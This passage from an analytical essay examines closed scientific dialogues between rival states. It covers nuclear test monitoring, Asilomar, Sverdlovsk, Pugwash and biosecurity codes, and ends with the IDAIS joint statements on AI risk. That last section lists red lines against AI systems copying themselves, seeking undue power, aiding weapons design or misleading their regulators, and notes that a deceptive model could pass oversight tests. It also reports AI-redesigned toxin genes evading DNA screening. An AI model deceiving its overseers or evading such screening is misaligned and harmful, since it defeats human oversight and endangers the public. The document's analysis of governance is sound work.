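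The first formal talks took place over two days that October, with six Chinese participants and an interpreter. Zhu Guangya, a leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, had needed permission for them from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military authority. The physicist Hu Side recalled in 2012 that the Chinese participants reported every night to Zhu, who suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. Panofsky, who did not know this, gave Zhu a brief report on the talks at the closing banquet and noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

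The Americans nevertheless learned much about China's reasoning. In May one participant explained that China would prefer a quota of nuclear tests to a complete ban because it still needed to check that its weapons were reliable. In October Hu said that a ban on tests above 10 kilotons would have little military meaning, since the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, which he called the major problem, usually had a smaller yield. The Americans heard in private conversations that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. Officially, it still wanted the superpowers to make deep cuts first and to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A joint communiqué would probably have had to repeat that position.

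The dialogue introduced the Chinese scientists to a new profession. In 1991 they formed the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, with Zhu as chairman. He also helped to make arms control physics a branch of applied physics and began training students in it. The group and the trained specialists are the best evidence that the dialogue had an effect that outlasted any one meeting, although every member of the group worked for the government.

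There is less evidence that the talks changed Chinese policy. China eventually dropped its demand for a right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering, and Panofsky thought that CISAC's arguments had probably helped. But He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had resisted those arguments, insisted that he changed his mind because he realised how much radioactive pollution the explosions would cause. Garwin counted China's signature of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 among the dialogue's achievements. Wang thinks the talks may have had some influence but says that restrictions on Chinese archives make it hard to judge.

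Knowledge of arms control also helped China's weapons programme. When the United States proposed a comprehensive test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues understood where international policy was heading. They prepared China for a ban, but also persuaded their government to speed up its tests so that it could finish its weapons first. China announced a moratorium in July 1996, a few hours after its last test.

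According to Garwin, CISAC and its Chinese counterpart arranged the first meeting between experts from the two countries' nuclear laboratories. The laboratories then worked together, and the American ones supplied sensors and computers for a joint demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. Their cooperation ended in 1999, when a congressional investigation known as the Cox Report led to accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. The CISAC dialogue continued. When the Obama administration later wanted to revive cooperation on nuclear security, China demanded a letter apologising for the report and stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Congress refused to send one.

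Confidentiality may have made the damage worse. The scientists had published very little to show the public what they had and had not exchanged, and China was now asking for the kind of official public statement that these contacts had never included. But a full public account would have revealed details of how the two countries protect their nuclear material.

In 2008 CISAC and the Chinese group jointly published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. It was safer to sign than a policy statement because it committed neither government to anything. It was probably also more useful than a vague policy statement, because the two groups had to agree on what each term meant and people who had never attended a meeting could use it.

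### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

American scientists had wanted seismic instruments inside the Soviet Union since before the black box proposal of 1962. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, hoping the United States would follow. That autumn, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government might let outsiders install some seismic instruments. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a plan, but the Soviet foreign ministry found it unacceptable. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested trying the Soviet Academy instead, and Sagdeev's delegation liked the idea when it visited Virginia in March 1986.

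At the Moscow workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel organised in May, the NRDC's plan beat two others because it did not need Washington's cooperation. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that an American team set up the first of three stations around the test site in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July. The agreement also provided for three stations around the American test site in Nevada. In Kazakhstan, crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less noise than at the surface. The permanent instruments were designed to record ground movements ranging from slow waves that take an hour to pass to vibrations of 100 cycles per second. Soviet staff would run the stations, and scientists from both countries would have the data.

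On 21 July the temporary equipment recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away. The signal was clear up to at least 30 cycles per second. Such high frequencies could help seismologists study small explosions, but they fade with distance, which is one reason to put instruments inside the country.

The stations could also help with a dispute about cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But the hard rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less of an explosion's energy than the softer rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a larger seismic signal there.

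As a simplified example, suppose a tenfold increase in yield raises the measured magnitude by 0.75, and an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.3 higher than one of the same yield in Nevada. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then appear to be an illegal test of about 375 kilotons.

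The Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons when the stations opened, so the scientists began by recording background noise and earthquakes. In *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (Los Angeles Times, 1986), team member Jon Berger said they were very pleased with the amount of data. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were. This was useful for designing a monitoring network, but it could not show that a network would detect a test that a government was trying to hide.

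Von Hippel, who helped organise the project and so is not a neutral judge, thinks it probably had a bigger political impact than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its own territory. There is also evidence of official use, as the US Air Force took over the NRDC's monitoring programme and paid for it from 1988, according to Cochran's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

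That year the two governments also ran their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from both countries measured a nuclear explosion at each test site. They exchanged records of past tests and then spent two months in Geneva discussing every possible error. The Soviet weapons scientist Evgeniy Avrorin thought these discussions were the most important part. The governments had their own strong reason to run the experiment, since doubts about Soviet compliance had kept the US Senate from approving the 1974 treaty. The private stations probably made the experiment easier to agree to, but Lowenthal's account does not show that they caused it.

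### A warhead on the Black Sea

By 1989 the question Kokoshin had found difficult was holding up a treaty on strategic weapons. The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and said inspectors could verify them. The United States was ahead in these missiles and said verification was impossible. The US Navy also refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and did not want Soviet inspectors aboard.

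American and Soviet physicists had already calculated, in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), that ordinary unshielded warheads should be detectable from tens of metres away. The paper appeared in *Science & Global Security*, a new joint arms control journal of the kind Soviet editors had been unable to promise in 1962.

On 5 July 1989 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy tested several detectors on the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. Von Hippel's article reports the main results:

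| Team | Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC | High-resolution gamma-ray detector | On the launcher, above the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet Institute of Earth Physics | Gamma-ray detector with lower resolution | On the launcher | Similar measurements to the NRDC's |
| Kurchatov Institute | Neutron counters | Helicopter | Detected the warhead from up to 70 metres |
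| Soviet Geochemistry Institute | Large gamma-ray detector | Ship passing alongside | Did not detect the warhead |

The Americans measured gamma rays for about 20 minutes through 8 centimetres of steel. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, which appear as peaks on a graph. A peak at 186 kiloelectronvolts came from uranium-235, and peaks at 375 and 414 came from plutonium-239. The Americans could therefore confirm that the launcher contained a nuclear warhead without relying on a Soviet officer's word.

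Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, concluded that their equipment could probably have identified the warhead's uranium and plutonium from 4 metres away without revealing detailed information about its design. The chief designer of Soviet nuclear weapons, who had supervised the experiment, agreed that it did not give away technical details. The Americans did learn some things they had not expected, including that almost all of the uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had previously been in a reactor.

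Distance seriously limited detection. At 70 metres, the helicopter picked up about one neutron per second from the warhead. Because radiation spreads out as it travels, the same equipment at 700 metres would pick up at most a hundredth of that, or one neutron every 100 seconds, which would be very hard to distinguish from the natural background.

This mattered in Moscow too because, according to Sagdeev, some leaders had been attracted to a Soviet institute's claim that it could find warheads from 100 kilometres away by detecting radioactive argon on the wind. The experiment showed a much shorter range. It also gave a little support to Gorbachev's 1987 claim that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons without boarding a ship, but only for an unshielded warhead on a ship that let a helicopter come within 70 metres.

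The warhead on the *Slava* was easy to find because it sat in an exposed launcher above the deck. The experiment did not answer critics, including representatives of the US Navy, who argued that a country could shield its warheads, keep them below deck or store them on shore. Lowenthal calls the experiment a diplomatic success but "not a model for scientific research", since the scientists had one day, took few measurements and could not follow up. He credits it with opening the way to verified dismantlement of warheads, but names no agreement that used its results.

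### Permission, politics and proof

Both public projects depended on private conversations. Velikhov made his offer to von Hippel at a conference and could carry it out because of his personal relationship with Gorbachev. The projects also needed permission from the Soviet government, which chose the ship and could have closed the stations. A government that wants to hide something can refuse such access or allow it only where it has nothing to hide. People in a closed meeting can ask about what is hidden, as Doty did about chemical stockpiles, but they cannot check the answer.

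American officials had a different complaint about the seismic project. Colonel Ed Nawrocki worked for Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who opposed a complete test ban. Nawrocki explained that Perle's office had made verification its main public argument against a ban because it was a "showstopper", and said the NRDC had set out to undermine that argument. Von Hippel takes this as a sign that governments avoid research that might weaken their case. But Nawrocki also had a fair point, because a private group had made an agreement with a rival state's academy in support of a Soviet initiative that the elected American government had rejected. CISAC largely avoided this problem. Its members met State Department officials before they flew to Beijing in October 1988, and the American ambassador encouraged them when they arrived.

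Soviet scientists also faced criticism when they went public. In 1986 Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a book in Russian and English arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat American space-based missile defences with much cheaper countermeasures. Angry citizens wrote letters demanding that the three be prosecuted for giving away secrets. Von Hippel admits that they had almost no direct effect on the American debate they were trying to influence, but he believes they helped persuade Gorbachev to rely on countermeasures instead of building a matching system.

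Better evidence did not end the argument over a test ban. Van der Vink and Paine accuse the ban's opponents of exaggerating the uncertainties in seismic monitoring during the negotiations of 1982 to 1990, and of presenting them as a fatal flaw. At a CISAC symposium in 2011, Paul Robinson, an American veteran of the official 1988 experiment, still called a comprehensive ban unverifiable. Cochran and Sagdeev replied that the remaining problems were political and logistical.

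## What have open and closed meetings on biological risks produced?

Scientists who discuss biological dangers depend heavily on what the other participants choose to tell them, because biology has no detection methods comparable to those for nuclear weapons. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, and the *Slava* experiment showed that a detector can find an unshielded warhead. But the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a freezer full of anthrax gives off no signal.

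### Asilomar and the press

The most famous of these meetings, the Asilomar conference, was mostly about accidents. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself. Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The committee also called for the conference, an international meeting held on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975.

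Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers had limited attendance to get the "most frank and searching analysis" of the risks, but they let reporters hear all of it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, lists 16 journalists, who agreed as a condition of attending not to file a story until the conference was over.

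The organisers taped the sessions for an archive. Any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, but nobody did. When participants noticed the reporters' own microphones, they allowed recording for note-taking but not for broadcast. The organisers published no proceedings and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to forbid anyone to copy the tapes.

An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, had almost the opposite rules. About 100 scientists discussed the dangers of tumour viruses with no press present, and the editors then published the proceedings. These included, under the speakers' names, an exchange between Francis Black of Yale and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. Black said that if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the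 research.

Participants in the 1975 meeting also argued openly in front of reporters. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and then corrected their grammar. Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. This seems to differ from the Federal Reserve, where the prospect of publication reduced open disagreement. But a biologist who quarrelled with Watson in front of *Rolling Stone* risked embarrassment at worst, not an accusation of serving the Kremlin.

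Berg later defended involving the public by writing, in a 2004 article quoted in Sandwalk (2007), that "we gained the public's trust" because the people who raised the alarm were the ones doing the research. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that informing the public had encouraged responsible debate and helped to avoid restrictive national laws. They had organised the conference and were looking back after twenty uneventful years. Trust came slowly, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he first tried to avoid the question, then said it had been right "in that time and place" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*).

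### From a show of hands to federal rules

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises two principles that the Asilomar conference agreed on. Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as special laboratories, or biological, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment at the conference.

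Suppose an accident releases a million bacteria. If one in a hundred can survive outside the laboratory, about 10,000 will. If scientists have weakened the strain so that only one in a hundred million can survive, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any will. Using weakened bacteria can therefore make up for some of the flaws in a laboratory's walls and filters.

The organising committee wrote a draft statement during the last night, and participants had one morning to discuss it. Brenner forced an early vote on whether research should resume with safeguards, and participants overwhelmingly supported it. Someone shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's text. After the lunch bell, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted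 against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Anderson, who thought the exercise slightly comic, voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues.

Berg and the other organisers then rewrote the text, using the votes and letters that arrived afterwards. *Science* published it on 6 June under the five organisers' names. The Asilomar consensus is therefore a committee statement, though it had a much better mandate than most.

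It also had immediate effects. On 28 February, the day after the vote, a new advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee later used one working group's report, which set out detailed classes of experiment, as a template for its recommendations. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. Fredrickson ran the NIH for most of this period, so he is not a neutral source on the guidelines, but the dates and documents in his account are easy to check.

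Few dialogues could hope to have their conclusions put into effect so directly. Berg's committee had asked the NIH to set up the advisory committee, and the NIH was the conference's main sponsor. The agency was waiting for the text and could enforce it because American biologists needed its grants. None of this required rival states to rely on one another.

### The subject the organisers ruled out

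Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. At the end, one of them, the nucleic acid chemist A. A. Bayev, said that he and his colleagues agreed with the consensus, and that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But participants ignored a plea for support sent by Alexander Goldfarb, a molecular biologist who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, according to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

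The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. On the eve of the conference, one working group had proposed that the final declaration call for an international treaty against genetically altered microorganisms for military use. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting for the organisers, said that the new technique was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the conference was not designed to address this. In the last session, participants asked what had happened to the proposal. Baltimore said the organisers had deliberately left it out because opinion was split and some people saw it as a question of free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise sentence that no longer mentioned weapons. It said that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

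By then the Soviet Union had started a programme, code-named Ferment, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Nothing in Fredrickson's account suggests that any of the five Soviet scientists mentioned it, and they could not have done so safely, whether or not journalists were present. Their attendance does not show how much each of them knew about the programme.

The organisers' omission of a session on weapons probably made little difference to Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force a month after Asilomar. A government prepared to violate a treaty would not have stopped for a resolution by biologists. A session on weapons might have helped the Americans more. After the conference, Baltimore suggested a treaty, and an official from the US arms control agency had to telephone him to explain that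 the convention already covered new biological weapons.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence analysts suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

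An investigator with access to autopsy samples, home and work addresses, and weather records could have told the two explanations apart, but all of this evidence was in the Soviet Union. People who eat infected meat usually develop anthrax in the gut, and the cases occur where the meat was distributed. People who inhale spores develop severe bleeding around the lymph nodes in the chest, and the cases occur downwind of the source.

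Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s, repeatedly asked to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986, Soviet officials instead let him discuss the outbreak in Moscow with physicians who had dealt with it. In 1988, Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented their account to government and private specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson judged the explanation plausible because it was medically coherent and outbreaks from infected livestock did happen in the region. The US government did not withdraw its accusation.

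The Soviet physicians' account helped their government, much as General Talensky's boast about mobile missiles had in 1962, and they took no obvious risk in giving it. Their visit still looked like a disclosure that builds trust, because they were showing foreigners details of an episode that their government had kept quiet about for years. In a private meeting with the American academy's committee in 1986, a Soviet participant had offered similar reassurance, saying that the convention's members were satisfied with how all countries had carried it out.

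Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and several colleagues finally visited the city that year and again in 1993. They interviewed survivors and families, worked out where victims had been during the day, and published the results in *Science* in November 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

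Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies after the KGB took the hospital's records. The 42 cases they published with colleagues in 1993 pointed to inhaled anthrax. Meselson himself led the study that proved he had been wrong in 1988.

A closed meeting in 1988 could not have settled how the disease spread, because everyone in the room depended on the same few witnesses. But the participants could have asked for a weather report and the addresses where ten victims spent their days. Suppose the suspected downwind strip held a twentieth of the city's population. If meat had spread the disease evenly across the city, the chance that ten unrelated victims all spent their days in that strip would be 1 in 20^10, or about one in ten trillion. This calculation is oversimplified, since meat from a single shop could also produce a cluster,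 but the addresses and weather report would still have been more useful than hours of expert testimony. A refusal to provide them would also have been informative.

Admitting reporters, as Asilomar did, would not have been enough either. Sixteen reporters could have published the tainted meat story around the world without being able to test it. Publication does help if it reaches someone who knows the story is false, as Abramova and Grinberg did. But they could not safely contradict their government until the political system that threatened them had collapsed.

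### Pugwash and the problem of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could consult the accused or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1981 Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist on chemical and biological weapons, told a Pugwash workshop that Sverdlovsk had shown these arrangements to be "dangerously inadequate". His paper, which Pugwash (1981) printed in part, discussed how to avoid repeating the mistake in a chemical weapons treaty.

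Pugwash had discussed chemical and biological weapons since 1959, and the Geneva meeting was its eighth workshop on chemical warfare alone. The 27 participants attended in a personal capacity, but many had official jobs. They included a US Army colonel, two scientists from Moscow, and two men from China's defence ministry, who were the first Chinese participants in a Pugwash meeting since 1960. Meselson also attended. According to the newsletter's editor, Martin Kaplan, the "principal actors" had asked Pugwash to keep working on the subject because it could explore on-site inspection without the constraints of official negotiations.

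Pugwash combined private discussion with a fairly informative public record. It published the participants' names and a report that the group had agreed on, but did not attribute any views to individuals. The main conclusions were specific:

- The treaty should cover all toxic substances unless their type and quantity suited a permitted purpose.
- International inspectors should be present while countries destroyed their stockpiles.
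- A country with a suspicion should first raise it privately, then go to a standing group of experts, who would advise whether an inspection could help.

At the time, the two superpowers had recorded agreement only on challenge inspections, which the accused country could refuse. Perry Robinson noted that the Soviet Union apparently saw no need for routine inspections. The workshop participants nevertheless agreed that some on-site inspection was necessary and that it should be as unintrusive as possible. Because nobody signed the report, an outsider cannot tell whether the two Soviet scientists had accepted more than their government had or had decided not to object.

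The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments adopted in 1992 and opened for signature in 1993, contains recognisable versions of much of this. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Inspectors watch the destruction of stockpiles, and a member can seek clarification from another member or demand an inspection on its territory. The workshop had estimated that destroying existing stocks would take at least ten years, and the treaty gave countries ten. The United States finished in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline of 2007.

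The resemblance is good evidence that Pugwash was working on the right problems, but not that it supplied the answers. The workshop said it was reaffirming its view of the treaty's scope, and its report took the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" from the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments had also already been exchanging proposals on inspection for years. Pugwash's best-documented contribution was the more modest one of giving negotiators and weapons specialists, over many meetings, a place to work through details that their governments were not ready to discuss officially.

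British Pugwash makes two larger claims. The first is that the workshops helped lay the framework for the chemical treaty, which "owed a great deal" to Perry Robinson. The second is that the biological treaty resulted from close cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and Solly Zuckerman, the chairman of a UN-appointed committee. The first claim is plausible, but the second leaves out President Nixon's surprise decision in November 1969 to abandon American biological weapons, which Cobb treats as the step that led to the biological treaty. Cobb thinks Meselson's friendship with Henry Kissinger played a significant role in that decision. If so, the most important scientific advice on the subject passed privately between two American friends.

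### The Tianjin Guidelines

A biologist deciding whether to run an experiment is more likely to look at an institution's rules than at a treaty, which binds governments. In 2015 China suggested that members of the Biological Weapons Convention adopt a model code of conduct for scientists, and it later submitted a draft with Pakistan. Governments were slow to agree on it. Tianjin University's biosafety centre then developed the idea with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. Participants at an international workshop in Tianjin discussed the code in 2018. Scientists from about twenty countries worked on the final text, which the three organisations released as the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021.

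This reversed the usual route, because a stalled official proposal became an unofficial text that American and Chinese experts could improve without negotiating for their governments. They worked on it during the pandemic, while the two governments were accusing each other over the origins of COVID-19. Continuing to work together then is good evidence of trust.

The ten principles cover:

1. ethical standards
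2. laws and norms
3. responsible conduct of research
4. respect for research participants
5. management of the research process
6. education and training
7. dissemination of findings
8. public engagement
9. the role of institutions
10. international cooperation

Few people would object to any of these, which helps explain why the drafters could agree. The guidelines are meant for institutions to draw on when they write or amend their own codes, so they set no limits on particular experiments and provide for no inspectors.

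The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines, and the World Health Organization referred to them in its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. China and other countries took them back to the convention's review conference later that year, but the conference ended without endorsing them. Most of the organisations that have taken up the guidelines write guidance for other organisations. There is much less evidence of change in laboratories, and an endorsement by a network of academies does not establish that any of their members' laboratories changed what they do. A convincing example would be a university that changed its review procedure because of the guidelines and then altered or refused a project it would previously have approved.

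### Mirror life and AI

More recent statements concern mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

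In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The group included researchers at Chinese as well as American institutions, among them Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre. Some had a professional stake in the question. Kate Adamala, a chemist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped, which makes her support for the warning more persuasive than that of a scientist who never planned to build one.

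It is also easier to check whether laboratories follow this proposal than most others, because one that announces a self-replicating mirror bacterium will clearly have ignored the warning. It is harder to decide how far earlier research can go before it becomes dangerous. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so scientists have had to consider this question at meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and elsewhere.

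Zhang also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which concerns the use of AI to engineer biology. The signatories warn that AI could help malicious people obtain dangerous agents and could eventually help them design agents worse than any found in nature. They think such design could be feasible within a few years without sufficient safeguards. Four of the 43 listed signatories are at organisations in China: Zhang, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group. Many others work in the United States. None gives a Russian affiliation, a conspicuous gap because the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme.

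The signatories ask governments, companies and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". This request is so general that no government could be shown to have violated it. NTI published recommended actions separately, so people could sign the description of the danger without endorsing a particular remedy. That probably attracted more signatories from more countries, but the statement doesn't show whether the Chinese and American signatories would support the same rules.

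### Keeping dangerous details out

The statement on AI mentions toxins, viral genomes and ways around the screening of DNA orders, but gives no genetic sequences or instructions. Its purpose did not require any, so their absence alone does not prove that the drafters removed something. Still, anyone who writes about these risks has a reason for secrecy unrelated to protecting speakers, because instructions for making a dangerous virus are just as dangerous when their author is willing to be quoted.

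The Chatham House Rule does not prevent the spread of hazardous information, since it leaves everyone free to use what they hear. Organisers who want candour encourage participants to say more, but containing hazardous information requires participants to withhold some things even in a closed meeting. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) gave similar advice about AI in *International AI safety dialogues*. They worried that participants might teach one another how to build more powerful systems, and suggested prohibiting the sharing of technical specifics, choosing participants carefully, and focusing on conceptual questions.

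If scientists withhold details, outsiders have to take the danger partly on trust. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" appeared with a long technical report, since biologists were unlikely to give up a line of research over a few alarming paragraphs. But a malicious reader can also learn from a detailed warning where to look. Explaining the biology is probably worth that risk when nobody can yet build the weapon, but the case for doing so is weaker when the method already works.

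Researchers at Microsoft faced that second problem when they found that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software at DNA companies often missed them. They worked confidentially with the companies and other specialists on a fix before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The article described the weakness and the improved screening, which still missed some redesigned sequences. The most sensitive data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who is asking and why before it grants access.

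A similar arrangement could let scientists from rival states examine the evidence behind a joint warning without publishing it. It would work only if people outside the accused or interested government decided who could see the evidence. The Soviet authorities also considered their files on Sverdlovsk too sensitive to release, and keeping them secret hid evidence of a crime as well as information about a pathogen.

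## What have public statements by Chinese and Western AI scientists achieved?

Three of the four people in China who signed NTI's biosecurity statement, Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Brian Tse, have also signed joint warnings from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS is a series of closed meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, each of which ends with a public text. Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, founded IDAIS in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the internet company Baidu.

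Pugwash began with a manifesto that no Soviet scientist signed, and over time it left its public statements to a committee. Named Chinese and Western scientists have signed every IDAIS statement since the first.

### Talk, draft, sign, then meet officials

FAR.AI, an American AI safety nonprofit, organised the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop it and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. Heide also co-wrote the guide to AI safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues, which came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement.

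The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, set the pattern. The scientists discussed research and regulation and agreed on a statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or mention anything they agreed to do. In Venice that September, participants worked on the statement for the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. In London in April 2026, participants drafted and signed a statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

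Officials at these meetings keep their deniability because they can praise a statement in private and ignore it afterwards, while the scientists give up theirs by making the statement public. But the scientists finish the text before the officials arrive, so they don't have to negotiate its wording with a ministry present, though some may have consulted one beforehand.

The organisers call each text a consensus statement that grew out of the discussions, but they do not explain who writes the first draft, whether one person can block a sentence, or what happens to someone who disagrees. The Beijing participants had only a day, which they also used to share research agendas, so somebody probably brought a draft. The published lists of names do not record any reservations.

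The lists of signatories also omit some participants. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which his laboratory helped to host, but he is not among the signatories. Ya-Qin Zhang was one of the four conveners of the Venice meeting, but his name is missing from its list. Outsiders can't tell why the names are missing. Zhang's may have been left out by mistake, and Zhou may have needed permission to sign, left early or objected to a sentence.

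### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Main request | Who could act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register powerful AI models and shut down any that cross red lines | Governments and AI companies | Whether a country has a registration law |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Prevent five dangerous abilities or kinds of behaviour | Governments and AI companies | Some of the five, by testing models |
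| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare for emergencies, demand proof of safety and fund research on verification | States and their AI safety institutes | Whether the agreements and funds exist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Test for deception and set red lines that others can verify | AI companies, governments and a new international body | Test results, if companies release them |
| London, April 2026 | Prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Chiefly the American and Chinese governments | Several specific measures and a one-year forecast |

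The most precise request in the Oxford text, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in English and Chinese, is that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. Whether a company meets this target depends largely on the definition of safety. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research, including $200 million on studying dangerous behaviour and $900 million on getting its models to follow instructions. It spends about 7 per cent on safety if only the first item counts, and about 37 per cent if both do.

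In Beijing the scientists repeated the one-third request and specified the red lines that the Oxford text had only called for. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
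- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of these lines prohibit an ability, which a laboratory can test for before it releases a model. For example, testers can put a model in a sealed computer system, tell it to copy itself, and see whether it succeeds. The line about power concerns what a system does, and people will disagree about what counts as "unduly". The line about deception is the hardest to check, because a model that could consistently mislead its regulators would presumably pass their test.

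The signatories also introduced their red lines by claiming that scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", but the record of Pugwash supports a more modest claim.

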